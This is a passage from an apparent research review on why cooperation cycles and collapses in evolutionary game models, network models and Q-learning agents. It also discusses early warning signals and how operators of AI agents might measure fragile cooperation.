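The population can return to cooperation in the same indirect way. Among defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat is neutral, since it also defects in every round. If it drifts to a large enough share, a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its partner can invade, because it and suspicious tit-for-tat soon settle into mutual cooperation. García and van Veelen illustrate this for δ = 0.75. With the payoffs from their simulations (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the return requires about 26% suspicious players, while the collapse requires about 56% unconditional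 cooperators. These figures are for one route in each direction, and there are many others when the set of strategies is rich.

To test whether populations move this way, García and van Veelen simulated strategies as finite automata, machines that move between states and either cooperate or defect in each. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition, so any automaton could eventually appear. They ran populations of 512 and 1,024 players with a mutation probability of one in ten thousand. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations larger than 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000 players.

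This result depends on how the program detects that a population has left an equilibrium. García and van Veelen count a population as being at an equilibrium as long as the same one to three strategies make up at least 90% of it, so short-lived mutants don't affect the classification. For single strategies, an algorithm then computes the best possible reply to check whether any other strategy could beat the resident. In large populations, nearly all the strategies that became common were Nash equilibria. The simulation results are therefore consistent with equilibrium theory about where populations stay, and they also show how populations leave.

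García and van Veelen conclude that greater intelligence would not end the cycles. Their proof covers every deterministic strategy, including some that no computer could carry out, and shows that for each equilibrium, some sequence of newcomers can lead the population away from it. The proof doesn't establish how long that would take.

### How long each state lasts

Simpler models showed cycles long before this. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated a mixed population of memory-one strategies and found that cooperation rose and fell either periodically or chaotically. Small but recurrent invasion attempts by several strategies at once could keep the population from stabilizing. Adding generous tit-for-tat raised the level of cooperation considerably and could keep it steady for long periods.

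Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, reduced the model to the strategies always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Finite populations moved through the three in that order and then back to always-defect. Always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium (the only one in which a player who switches strategy alone always gets a lower payoff), yet populations could spend almost all their time at tit-for-tat.

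A short calculation shows how this happens. It uses Stewart and Plotkin's copying rule with σ = 1 and average payoffs per round at δ = 0.9. Mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or disappears before the next arrives, and each mutation is equally likely to produce either of the other two strategies. The population's time is then divided among the three strategies as follows.

| Players | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate |
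|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% |

With 100 players, a tit-for-tat newcomer takes over a population of defectors with probability 4.4%. An always-cooperate newcomer takes over a tit-for-tat population with probability 1%, by drift alone. A defector takes over an always-cooperate population with probability 87%. The population therefore stays at tit-for-tat for a long time and at always-cooperate for hardly any time, even though every collapse passes through always-cooperate.

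The steps also differ greatly in speed. When always-cooperate successfully drifts from one player to all 100, it takes about 200 copying opportunities per player. Defection then spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in only about 15. The collapse is sudden in the sense that it is more than ten times as fast as the drift that made it possible, even though nothing in the game changed.

The second row of the table shows that a larger population can be worse for cooperation. Tit-for-tat does better than always-defect only when its share of the population is above p* from the equilibrium analysis, about 6% at δ = 0.9. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* calls this threshold an invasion barrier. In a small population, a few tit-for-tat players arising by chance can be enough to pass it, but a population of 1,000 needs about 60. Nowak found the opposite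 effect of size, with all memory-one strategies available and a much higher mutation rate. The effect of population size thus depends on which strategies can appear and how often.

Other studies trace the cycles to different causes. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied the same three strategies in an infinite population, with a small cost for playing tit-for-tat. For some combinations of this cost and the mutation rate, the population cycled regularly without any randomness. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, showed that chance can sustain oscillations in a finite population where the infinite model spirals into a fixed point. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), learning agents can also cycle, and the noise comes from judging their opponents' strategies from small samples of moves.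 Because these different mechanisms produce similar cycles, seeing such cycles in a record of cooperation is poor evidence of what causes them.

*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) found that even the finite game can produce stable cycles when strategies can react differently to an unexpected first move. In these cycles, cooperators return after a period of defection.

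### When partners become unpredictable

In the cycles above, cooperation collapses under fixed conditions. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) instead asked which conditions lead a population to cooperate or defect in the long run. They placed 1,024 players on a 32 × 32 grid, where each played its eight nearest neighbours once per update for 500,000 updates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's five "genes" were its probability of cooperating on the first move and its four memory-one probabilities, all starting at 0.5. At each update, a fraction r of the players died and copies of successful players took their places. Each gene in a copy had a probability μ of mutating to a random value between 0 and 1.

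When μ and r were low, the populations evolved to cooperate cautiously, with average probabilities of cooperating of 0.99 after CC, 0.23 after CD, 0.32 after DC and 0.45 after DD. When either rate was high, they evolved to defect. Iliopoulos and colleagues measured this switch as the frequency of mutual cooperation minus that of mutual defection, divided by their sum, which falls from positive to negative at a critical mutation rate. Cooperation survived over a smaller range of conditions when new players could come from anywhere on the grid than when they had to be offspring of a neighbour.

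They attribute the switch to a loss of predictability. A conditional cooperator gives up a sure gain because it expects its partner to reciprocate, and evolution can make that expectation accurate only if future partners resemble past ones. As evidence, they report that cooperation withstood a higher total mutation rate when players remembered two rounds instead of one. A memory of three rounds raised the limit further.

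The mutation results are better evidence for this explanation than the replacement results, because a higher mutation rate makes partners less predictable without shortening their matches. Replacement does shorten matches, since a pair continues only if both players survive. The continuation probability is (1 − r)², so the average match falls from about 50 rounds at r = 1% to about 5 at r = 10%. Some of the harm from replacement is therefore the familiar effect of a lower δ.

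Iliopoulos and colleagues also switched the mutation rate abruptly from a value that favoured defection to one that favoured cooperation, and back. The population adapted quickly both times. Under the same conditions, runs started from 16 different deterministic strategies ended in the same place. This collapse therefore seems to reverse when conditions improve, unlike the permanent breakdown between two grim-trigger players. It may also be less abrupt than the comparison with a phase transition suggests. The measure is an average over the ancestors of surviving players in 80 runs, so it can cross zero without any one population collapsing suddenly.

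Mutation can help cooperation as well as harm it. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) argues that it helps, and Nowak's populations did best with frequent mutation. One likely reason is that mutation supplies a few defectors, which keep reciprocators from drifting towards unconditional cooperation. Similarly, in the populations Iliopoulos and colleagues studied, the gene for behaviour after mutual defection drifted while everyone cooperated, then returned to its useful value when defectors invaded. Moderate mutation may therefore maintain the ability to punish, though too much makes reciprocity useless.

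### When the payoffs evolve too

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, conditions change because the population's own payoffs evolve. The payoffs start at B = 3 and C = 1 and move along the line B = 1.25C + 1.75, with each mutation changing B by at most 0.1. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100,000 separate populations. In each, they let only strategies evolve until the population reached equilibrium, then allowed payoffs to mutate as often as strategies.

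Stewart and Plotkin prove that the strategies that matter for long-run behaviour fall into three groups, and simulated populations spent more than 97% of their time in one of the three. In the conditions below, p_CD is the probability of cooperating after CD, and the other probabilities are defined the same way.

| Group | Defined by | Robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with itself | p_CC = 1 | p_DC < (B/C)(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < (B/C − 1)(1 − p_CD) |
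| Defects against itself | p_DD = 0 | p_CC < 1 − (B/C − 1)p_DC and p_CD < 1 − (B/C)p_DC |
| Alternates with itself | p_CD = 0, p_DC = 1 | p_CC < 2C/(B + C) and p_DD < (B − C)/(B + C) |

For generous tit-for-tat, with probabilities (1, q, 1, q), both requirements for cooperative strategies reduce to q < 1 − C/B. A player who defects once against this strategy saves C now and loses an average of (1 − q)B in the next round, so defecting lowers the player's total payoff as long as (1 − q)B is larger than C. With q = 0.5, the strategy is robust at the start, when the limit on q is 0.67, but stops being robust when B/C falls to 2, at C ≈ 2.33. By then the payoff from mutual cooperation has risen from 2 to 2.33.

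The next table shows the population at successive points along its line. The last two columns give the share of cooperative strategies that are robust and the share of defecting strategies that are robust, both calculated by integrating Stewart and Plotkin's conditions.

| C | B | B − C | B/C | Limit on q | Robust cooperative strategies | Robust defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
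| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 71% | 13% |
| 2.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.50 | 46% | 21% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 0.30 | 18% | 32% |

Tit-for-tat (q = 0) stays robust at every point on the line, so cooperation is always an equilibrium. But movement along the line makes it easier for a population to drift into strategies that defectors can invade. All cooperative strategies earn the same among themselves, so a cooperative population drifts among them. Most of the strategies it can drift into resist defectors at the start, but fewer than one in five do at C = 10. Selection favors each step along the line, because a mutant with a higher B − C earns more among cooperators and others copy it.

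Stewart and Plotkin use the same reasoning to approximate how long the population spends in each of the three groups. In their approximation, the population enters a group when a robust strategy takes over, and leaves when a random newcomer replaces a randomly chosen member of the group. The member is chosen at random because drift could by then have taken the population anywhere within the group. The approximation closely matched the simulations, even while payoffs were changing.

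In these results, the share of the 100,000 populations that cooperate falls steeply as more of them switch to defection, but this doesn't show how fast a single population collapses. Mutations are so rare in the model that each population has only one strategy at a time and switches from cooperation to defection in a single step, when a defecting strategy replaces the cooperative one.

Stewart and Plotkin prove that no defecting strategy is robust under weak selection, yet defectors still took over their simulated populations when they set σ to 0.01, so robustness doesn't fully explain the takeover. The shrinking set of robust cooperative strategies seems to matter more than the growing set of robust defecting ones.

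Whether cooperation collapses depends on how benefit and cost are linked. If B can rise while C stays at 1, the ratio B/C improves and cooperation lasts. Cooperation also takes over if costs rise faster than benefits. With B = 0.75C + 2.25, for example, B − C grows as C falls, so selection pushes C down. A population that starts among defectors at B = 6 and C = 5 moves towards B = 3 and C = 1, and cooperation takes over on the way. The outcome is similar on the original line if each player's mutation sets the benefit that the partner receives. A player then gains by lowering its own cost, and B/C rises even though the reward for mutual cooperation falls.

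The slope of the line also matters because the ratio B/C approaches it as costs grow. The ratio therefore falls towards 1.25 in the main simulations, but it never falls below 2 if the slope is 2. Stewart and Plotkin found that the collapse persists for slopes up to 2, though to varying degrees.

Populations can move out of defection after a collapse. In another version, exploited cooperators could evolve to recover a fraction α of the benefit they would otherwise lose. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators then gained from a higher α. Once α exceeded C/B, cooperating with a defector gave a higher payoff than mutual defection. The game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and most populations settled into taking turns.

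Longer memory gives some protection against defectors. Stewart and Plotkin (2016) found in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* that longer memory increases the share of cooperative strategies that are robust in small groups, while larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain. This is compatible with García and van Veelen's claim that sophistication doesn't end the cycles, because a larger share of robust strategies can lengthen the cooperative periods without making them permanent.

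### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Models in which agents are copied according to payoff fit some AI systems well. An operator who regularly replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones follows almost exactly this process, as do users who switch to whichever agent earns them more. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* combines genetic selection with deep reinforcement learning, and researchers have also begun to study selection among LLM agents. The fit depends on what the operator scores. Defectors can spread by exploiting cooperators if each agent is scored on its own payoff. Scoring agents on their group's total payoff removes this advantage when 2R > T + S, because a defector then gains less than its partner loses.

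Retraining fits these models less well. A training algorithm changes an agent to raise its reward, whereas mutations in these models arise regardless of their effect on payoff. A developer may also update every copy of an agent at once, in which case the new strategy doesn't have to spread from a single player, and the invasion barrier and the 1/N chance don't apply. Such an update could end or restore cooperation in one step.

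Retraining could plausibly have an effect similar to drift, although none of these models includes retraining. If agents meet only cooperative partners during training, their payoffs don't depend on how they would respond to a defection. Changes made for other reasons could then weaken that response without lowering their training payoffs. Measures of ordinary cooperation wouldn't reveal the weakening, but an operator could check for it by testing agents against a defector.

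The results also depend on which new strategies appear. Stewart and Plotkin usually draw mutants uniformly from all memory-one strategies, but editing a prompt or fine-tuning a model does not sample strategies uniformly. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced uniform mutation with other reasonable schemes in two well-known models and got less cooperation in both. The set of available strategies also matters, and *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes choosing it by explicit principles, the first of which is that the set be unbiased. Stewart and Plotkin's result that robustness depends only on B/C is easier to carry over to other settings. It implies that multiplying every payoff by ten should leave the robust strategies unchanged, which experimenters can test on LLM agents.

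Time scales are another difficulty. In supplementary runs, Stewart and Plotkin's populations each went through 500,000 mutations, far more than a few dozen agents revised once a week would ever undergo. These models can therefore show that a cooperative population is vulnerable, but not when it will collapse. Cycles can also appear in shorter runs, however. According to García and van Veelen, they appeared in Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary simulation, which had 20 players and ran for only 50 to 150 generations.

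## Network models: tipping points and early warning signals

Many researchers who study lakes, coral reefs and past climates use a theory of tipping points to try to predict when a vulnerable system will collapse. According to this theory, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain tipping points, so an observer may be able to detect the danger in advance. A few studies have applied the idea to cooperation, mostly in networks, where each agent interacts only with its neighbours.

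### How a small change in conditions can end cooperation

A model with one variable is enough to explain the mechanism. Let x be the share of a large group that cooperates. From time to time, each defector looks at two other agents and starts to cooperate if both of them do. Each cooperator lapses into defection at a rate d, which stands for anything that makes cooperation harder. If a defector looks at one pair per unit of time on average, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

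dx/dt = x²(1 − x) − dx.

This is a mean-field model, an approximation in which each agent responds to the population average instead of to particular partners. The share stops changing at x = 0 and at

x = ½ ± √(¼ − d).

At d = 0.16 these two solutions are 80% and 20%. The group settles at 80% and returns there after any disturbance that leaves more than 20% of the agents cooperating. Below 20%, defectors find two cooperators too rarely for cooperation to survive. As d rises, the solutions move closer together until they meet at 50% when d = 0.25. Above that value neither exists, so a small increase in d past the threshold makes cooperation fall from about half the group to zero. This is called a fold bifurcation.

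Lowering d again does not bring cooperation back, because once everyone defects, nobody sees two cooperators. At d = 0.16, restoring cooperation would require getting more than a fifth of the group to cooperate at the same time.

The group can escape the trap more easily if each defector also starts to cooperate spontaneously at a rate of 0.01. Cooperation then collapses from 48% to 4% at d ≈ 0.26 and recovers only when d has fallen to about 0.18. Between these values, the group can be in either state, depending on its history (hysteresis).

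### Why recovery slows down

Near the upper solution of the simpler model, a small disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate λ = x(2x − 1). This rate falls to zero as x approaches 50%, so the recovery time 1/λ grows without limit, an effect called critical slowing down.

Slow recovery also shows up in ordinary data when random shocks keep hitting the group, because each shock arrives before the group has absorbed the last. Deviations pile up, which raises the variance, and each reading resembles the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, gives the standard formulas. If the shocks have a constant variance σ², the variance of x is σ²/(2λ), and the correlation between two readings a time Δt apart is e^(−λΔt). The table applies these formulas to the model, with readings one time unit apart.

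| Lapse rate d | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.2475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share cooperating | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Share below which cooperation dies out | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Recovery time | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 18 |
| Variance, compared with d = 0.09 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6 | 13 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

As d rises from 0.09 to 0.24, cooperation declines by a third, while the recovery time and the variance both increase sixfold. A further rise of just over 0.01 eliminates cooperation. The method's main attraction is that an observer could measure all three signals without knowing d or the equation.

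### A network that is richest when it is unstable

The best-known attempt to find early warning signals of a collapse of cooperation builds on a model from *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011). In the model, each of 100 agents plays the donation game with all its neighbours. The agents don't remember earlier moves, so they can't reciprocate. Cooperators survive only if the network keeps them close to one another and away from defectors.

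At each step a newcomer arrives and a randomly chosen agent leaves. The newcomer picks a role model and copies its strategy, apart from a small chance of taking the opposite one. It then links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. An agent's chance of becoming the role model is proportional to (1 + s)^payoff, where s is the strength of selection. (Cavaliere and colleagues write it as δ.)

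More links between cooperators raise their payoffs but also help defection spread. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earns 2k, while a defector in the same position earns 3k. The defector is therefore (1 + s)^k times as likely to become a role model. At s = 0.1, this factor is about 1.5 for agents with four cooperating neighbours and 6.7 for agents with twenty.

In a typical simulation, with b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, cooperators dominated for long periods, interrupted by short takeovers by defectors. The network broke up only after defectors had taken over. At that point nobody earned anything, so newcomers no longer favoured well-connected role models. In this model, fragmentation results from the collapse of cooperation, so it comes too late to warn of it. A pair of linked cooperators could later attract newcomers and rebuild the network.

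Cavaliere and colleagues measured a group's prosperity by its total payoff, as a percentage of what a fully connected network of cooperators would earn. At q = 0.6, cooperators lived in many separate clusters. Switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75, but prosperity was low because members had few partners. Raising q increased prosperity until the network became so dense that defectors could spread everywhere. Prosperity peaked close to the value of q at which switches were most frequent.

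They also derived a condition for cooperators to outnumber defectors on average, for weak selection, rare mutation and a large population of N agents:

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²)/(2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q).

With 100 agents, the required ratio is only about 1.07 at q = 0.85, and it doesn't reach 3 until q is above 0.99. But the simulated network at q = 0.85 had a ratio of 3, well above the requirement, and still collapsed repeatedly. A group can meet a condition on the long-run average and still often lose cooperation temporarily.

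### One cheater in a cooperative network

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, used the same model to look for warning signals. They kept 100 agents, b/c = 3 and p = 0.6, but removed mutation. Each experiment began with a network of cooperators, which was given 1,000 steps to settle. They then added one defector and followed the network until either the defectors or the cooperators had disappeared. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02.

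Cooperation withstood the cheater over a wide range of q. Beyond a threshold, the share of experiments in which cooperation survived dropped steeply. Stronger selection moved the threshold to a lower q, as the factor (1 + s)^k would suggest. The reverse experiment, with one cooperator in a network of cheaters, succeeded more often at low q, but no value of q made success certain. It took several cooperators at once to restore cooperation reliably. Similarly, in the one-variable model, a collapsed group needs a minimum share of cooperators to recover.

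They tracked four main indicators up to the value of q at which half of the experiments ended in collapse:

- the return rate, which is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to expel the cheaters
- the largest number of cheaters at any time during the experiment
- the average degree, or number of links per agent
- the ratio of links between cooperators to links between cooperators and cheaters.

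All four indicators changed before the threshold. As the risk of collapse grew, cheaters took longer to expel and reached larger numbers before they disappeared. The average degree rose most consistently across different strengths of selection. Under weak selection, however, it was accurate only close to the threshold, while the other three were moderately accurate further away. Most of the indicators also worked in runs with mutation, where cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

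The evidence for a true tipping point is weaker. Cavaliere and colleagues stress that the loss of cooperation is steep but continuous, and that slower recovery does not prove a bifurcation. The preprint presented the loss as having the features of a critical transition, but the published version describes it only as resembling one. Expulsion can slow without a bifurcation because a cheater with a large disadvantage disappears quickly, while one with almost no disadvantage can linger by chance.

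Two features of the design also make the signals look better than they would in practice. First, the published curves show the median return rate over all experiments, with takeovers by cheaters counted as zero, so the median falls as takeovers become common even if successful expulsions are no slower than before. Second, the average degree rises largely because q controls how many links newcomers make. There would be no reason to expect the same rise if something else, such as a fall in b/c, made cooperation fragile.

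The study also measured the response to a deliberate disturbance rather than watching a group and waiting. Near the threshold, this test is dangerous, because up to half of the added cheaters brought cooperation down.

### Signals in simulated public goods games

A research group at the University of Graz took the more passive approach. The group had already reported that early warning signals can appear in agent-based simulations of a repeated cooperation game. Füllsack, Kapeller and colleagues (2020) then tested a range of signals in *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation*. They used a public goods game, in which agents decide whether to pay into a common pool that grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally among them.

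Each of 200 to 500 agents started with a probability of contributing close to 1. Whenever an agent's payoff fell from one round to the next, it lowered this probability by an amount proportional to the cube of the share of free riders. Because of the cube, an agent reacted 15,625 times as strongly when half the group free-rode as when 2% did. Cooperation therefore declined slowly for a long time and then fell abruptly.

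After removing the trend from the data, Füllsack and colleagues found that the standard deviation rose before cooperation fell, but autocorrelation did not. Most of the other indicators, including skewness and measures of slow fluctuations, also failed. Researchers usually want at least two independent signals to agree before they accept a warning, so the standard method did poorly here.

Critical slowing down probably doesn't explain the rise in the standard deviation either. Agents in this model decide at random in every round, and the number of contributors varies most when each contributes with probability one half. As the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.5, this alone increases the standard deviation of the contribution rate by a factor of 3.6. Because the random choices in successive rounds are independent, autocorrelation would stay flat, as it did. The agents also never raise their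 probability of contributing during the decline, so the group has no cooperative equilibrium to return to more slowly.

Füllsack and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise an approaching fall. It classified 98.7% of the test series correctly in one version, and on new simulations it gave warnings well before the fall was visible in the data. But all the examples of stable groups in that version came from simulations with the learning rule switched off, so the network may have learned to detect whether agents were adjusting their behaviour at all, which is easier than detecting whether a group that adjusts is about to collapse.

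The pattern of links between agents can also hide a warning signal. In *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks*, Jäger, Hofer and colleagues (2017) simulated 500 agents with 2,500 links, in networks where a few agents had far more links than the rest. The chance that an agent would leave the first state, which could stand for cooperation, rose slowly. Each neighbour still in that state gave an agent that had left a 1% chance per step of returning. In most of these networks, the standard deviation and autocorrelation rose before the first state disappeared, but in the networks with the most unequal distribution of links, both fell. The signals reappeared when Jäger and colleagues weighted each agent by its number of links.

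A mean-field version of this model suggests that recovery can slow down before a gradual loss of cooperation as well as a sudden one, so slowing alone doesn't distinguish them. The average agent has ten neighbours, so if r is the chance of lapsing per step, the share still cooperating is about 1 − 10r. This share falls linearly to zero at r = 0.1, with no jump. The recovery rate is 0.1 − r, so recovery slows as r approaches that point.

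It is also unclear which agents to watch. Jäger and colleagues recovered the signal by giving more weight to the best-connected agents, but in the public goods game the neural network gave earlier warnings with data from the less central half of the population. In *Early warning signals from the periphery*, Füllsack, Reisinger and colleagues (2021) also recommend watching the less connected agents. An observer would do better to follow both groups separately than to choose one.

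### Collapses that come without warning

All these signals depend on a gradual approach to a threshold. A large enough shock can push a group out of its cooperative state while conditions stay constant. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) considered this possibility for abrupt changes in the past climate, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that such random transitions give no early warning. An extreme case of such a shock is the single accidental defection that ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

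Slower recovery can still indicate how vulnerable a group is to a shock, even if it can't predict the shock itself. In the one-variable model, cooperation at d = 0.09 survives a sudden loss of up to 80 percentage points, but at d = 0.24 it survives a loss of at most 20 points. Slow recovery is a useful indicator when it has the same cause as the vulnerability, as it does near a fold.

Cooperation can also withstand most disturbances but not one particular kind. Mathematicians call such a state a saddle. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, found saddles in a network whose agents play a snowdrift game, in which an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating against a defector. The agents switch to the more successful strategy and also replace their links. When they replaced links quickly, large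 outbreaks of defection interrupted long periods in which nearly everyone cooperated.

Nobody can predict the disturbance that triggers such an outbreak. Kuehn and colleagues instead tried to detect the outbreak while it is still small. Near a saddle, the distance from the old state grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. They tracked the share of cooperators and the density of links between cooperators and defectors. In a similar epidemic model, the links between infected and healthy agents gave an earlier warning than the number of infected agents. The method also performed better than chance on records of measles outbreaks in 60 British cities.

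This method should work well for defection spreading among anonymous strangers, because that also grows exponentially at first. It gives only a short warning, but it can do so even when conditions haven't changed.

Fast change can make early warning signals unreliable even when a fold exists. If d rises by 0.01 per time unit in the one-variable model, it goes from 0.16 to the threshold in nine time units, barely longer than the group takes to recover from a single disturbance at d = 0.24. Even when d is constant, estimating the variance accurately requires a long record. At d = 0.24, an estimate from 100 time units of data has a typical error of about 40%, because successive readings are so similar.

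The same sluggishness can give an operator time to react after d crosses the threshold. If d stops at 0.26, cooperation takes about 32 time units to fall from 60% to 40%, and bringing d back below 0.24 during that time would save cooperation. If d jumps to 0.35, the same fall takes only about four time units.

### The error of studying only the collapses

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records of systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can make a useless signal look successful. A prosecutor commits this fallacy by arguing that, because an innocent person is very unlikely to match the evidence, a person who matches is very unlikely to be innocent. This is a mistake because several innocent people may match in a city of millions.

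Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, and selected the 266 populations that collapsed by chance. In many of these, variance or autocorrelation rose far more before the collapse than in the populations that survived. Chance collapses happen through a quick run of losses, which raises both statistics. But when such a run begins, the population is still likely to recover, so a forecaster should not expect a collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* adds that any unusually large fluctuation produces the same pattern, whether or not it ends in collapse.

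Boettiger and Hastings suggest two remedies. One is to fit an explicit model of an approaching fold instead of looking for any rise in variance. This method produced no false alarms on the 266 chance collapses, though they warn that it isn't immune to the problem. The other remedy, and the only one that avoids the error entirely, is to run many copies of the same system and count every outcome, including the runs that didn't collapse.

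Even a signal that is more common before collapses can be of little use if collapses are rare. Suppose 5% of groups will collapse in the next month, and a signal appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. Then only 17% of the groups that show the signal will collapse. If 30% of groups were going to collapse, the figure would be 63%. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) recommends working out the trade-off between missed collapses and false alarms for each data set. It also finds that variance and similar statistics can be unreliable even when the system is approaching a fold.

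*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning in full to honey bees. It first checks whether colonies could plausibly have a tipping point and whether a model of it produces slowing down. It then examines whether realistic measurements would detect the slowing and whether the signal distinguishes colonies that collapse from those that survive. As the title states, the result was discouraging. Studies of cooperation have mostly dealt with the earlier steps, using simulations in which the researchers already knew that collapse was possible.

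### What an observer of AI agents could measure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these signals on interacting AI agents. The nearest recent work, *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment* (2026), concerns people. It uses r/place, a Reddit event in which millions of users drew pictures together on a shared canvas. One picture often replaced another rapidly, which provided thousands of transitions for testing a warning system. A replaced picture isn't a collapse of cooperation, but the study shows that a complete log can provide far more evidence than a few historical cases.

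Operators of AI agents could have logs of the same kind, and the network models suggest several quantities to compute from them.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Add one scripted defector and count the rounds until cooperation returns to its earlier level | The defector may cause a collapse |
| Variance and autocorrelation of the cooperation rate | Remove the trend and compare successive stretches of the log | Needs a long record and slow change |
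| Average number of partners | Count the links in the log | Useful only if dense links are what makes the group fragile |
| Growth of defection | Plot the logarithm of the number of defectors, or of cooperator–defector links | Works only after defection has begun |

Suweis and D'Odorico (2014), in *Early Warning Signs in Social-Ecological Networks*, propose another measure, the largest entry in the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of agents varies together. This measure could detect instability in one part of a network that doesn't show in the group average.

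Operators can often copy AI agents together with their memories, which is impossible with lakes or bee colonies. They can then put the scripted defector into the copy, where a collapse does no harm. They could also run a hundred copies under constant conditions and a hundred under worsening ones, the replication that Boettiger and Hastings ask for. The constant runs would show how often the warning signal appears when no threshold is near.

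The drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation leaves no variance to measure, but repeating the test at intervals would reveal it too, because the added defector would earn more each time.

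## Reinforcement learning: cooperation and breakdown between agents that learn

In most of these network models, agents follow fixed rules for copying one another or switching to defection. Agents that use reinforcement learning change their behaviour in response to the rewards they receive. When two of them play each other, cooperation can break down because their estimates of how much reward each action will bring have shifted, even though the game is unchanged and neither agent has been replaced.

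### How Q-learning works

The most widely studied method in this literature is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. An agent that remembers one round has four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) and two actions, so its table holds eight numbers. Each number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. After every round, the agent updates the number for the action it has just taken:

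new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. Without exploration, it might never learn that another action yields a higher reward.

If the other player's strategy never changes, an agent is learning about a fixed environment, and its estimates can settle on the correct values. A partner that also learns makes the environment non-stationary, because the payoff from cooperating today depends on what the partner has learned so far. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, point out that the theoretical guarantee of improvement no longer holds when several agents learn at the same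 time. Their agents discard past experience after every update because their partners may have changed since it was collected.

### How a small fall in an estimate can end cooperation

Suppose two Q-learners play a series of matches with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Each agent distinguishes only whether anyone has defected in the current match, which keeps the table small. Once someone has, both defect until the match ends, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 to each. Before that, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5, so both cooperate.

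Now the partner explores and defects. The first agent earns 0 in this round and can expect 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 from the rest of the match. Its estimate for cooperating falls to 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 6.9. The next table shows how a second exploratory defection soon afterwards affects that agent.

| Event | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.50 | 6.50 | Cooperate |
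| Partner defects at random | 6.90 | 6.50 | Cooperate |
| Five rounds of mutual cooperation | 7.01 | 6.50 | Cooperate |
| Partner defects at random again | 6.46 | 6.50 | Defect |

The estimate has fallen by only 14%, but the agent now defects at the start of every match unless it happens to explore. An observer who saw only the moves would have had no warning apart from the two slips. With eight or more rounds of mutual cooperation between the slips, the estimate would have stayed above 6.5. If the partner explores in one round out of ten, and half of its random choices are defections, about a third of slips are followed by another soon enough to cause the switch.

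The switch then changes what the partner should learn. The partner cooperates at the start of the next two matches and earns nothing, so its estimate for cooperating falls from 7.5 to 6.9 and then to 6.36, and it starts to defect as well. When both defect from the first round, a match is worth only 2.5, so after one such match both agents' estimates for defecting drop from 6.5 to 6.1. That is below their estimates for cooperating, so both return to cooperation.

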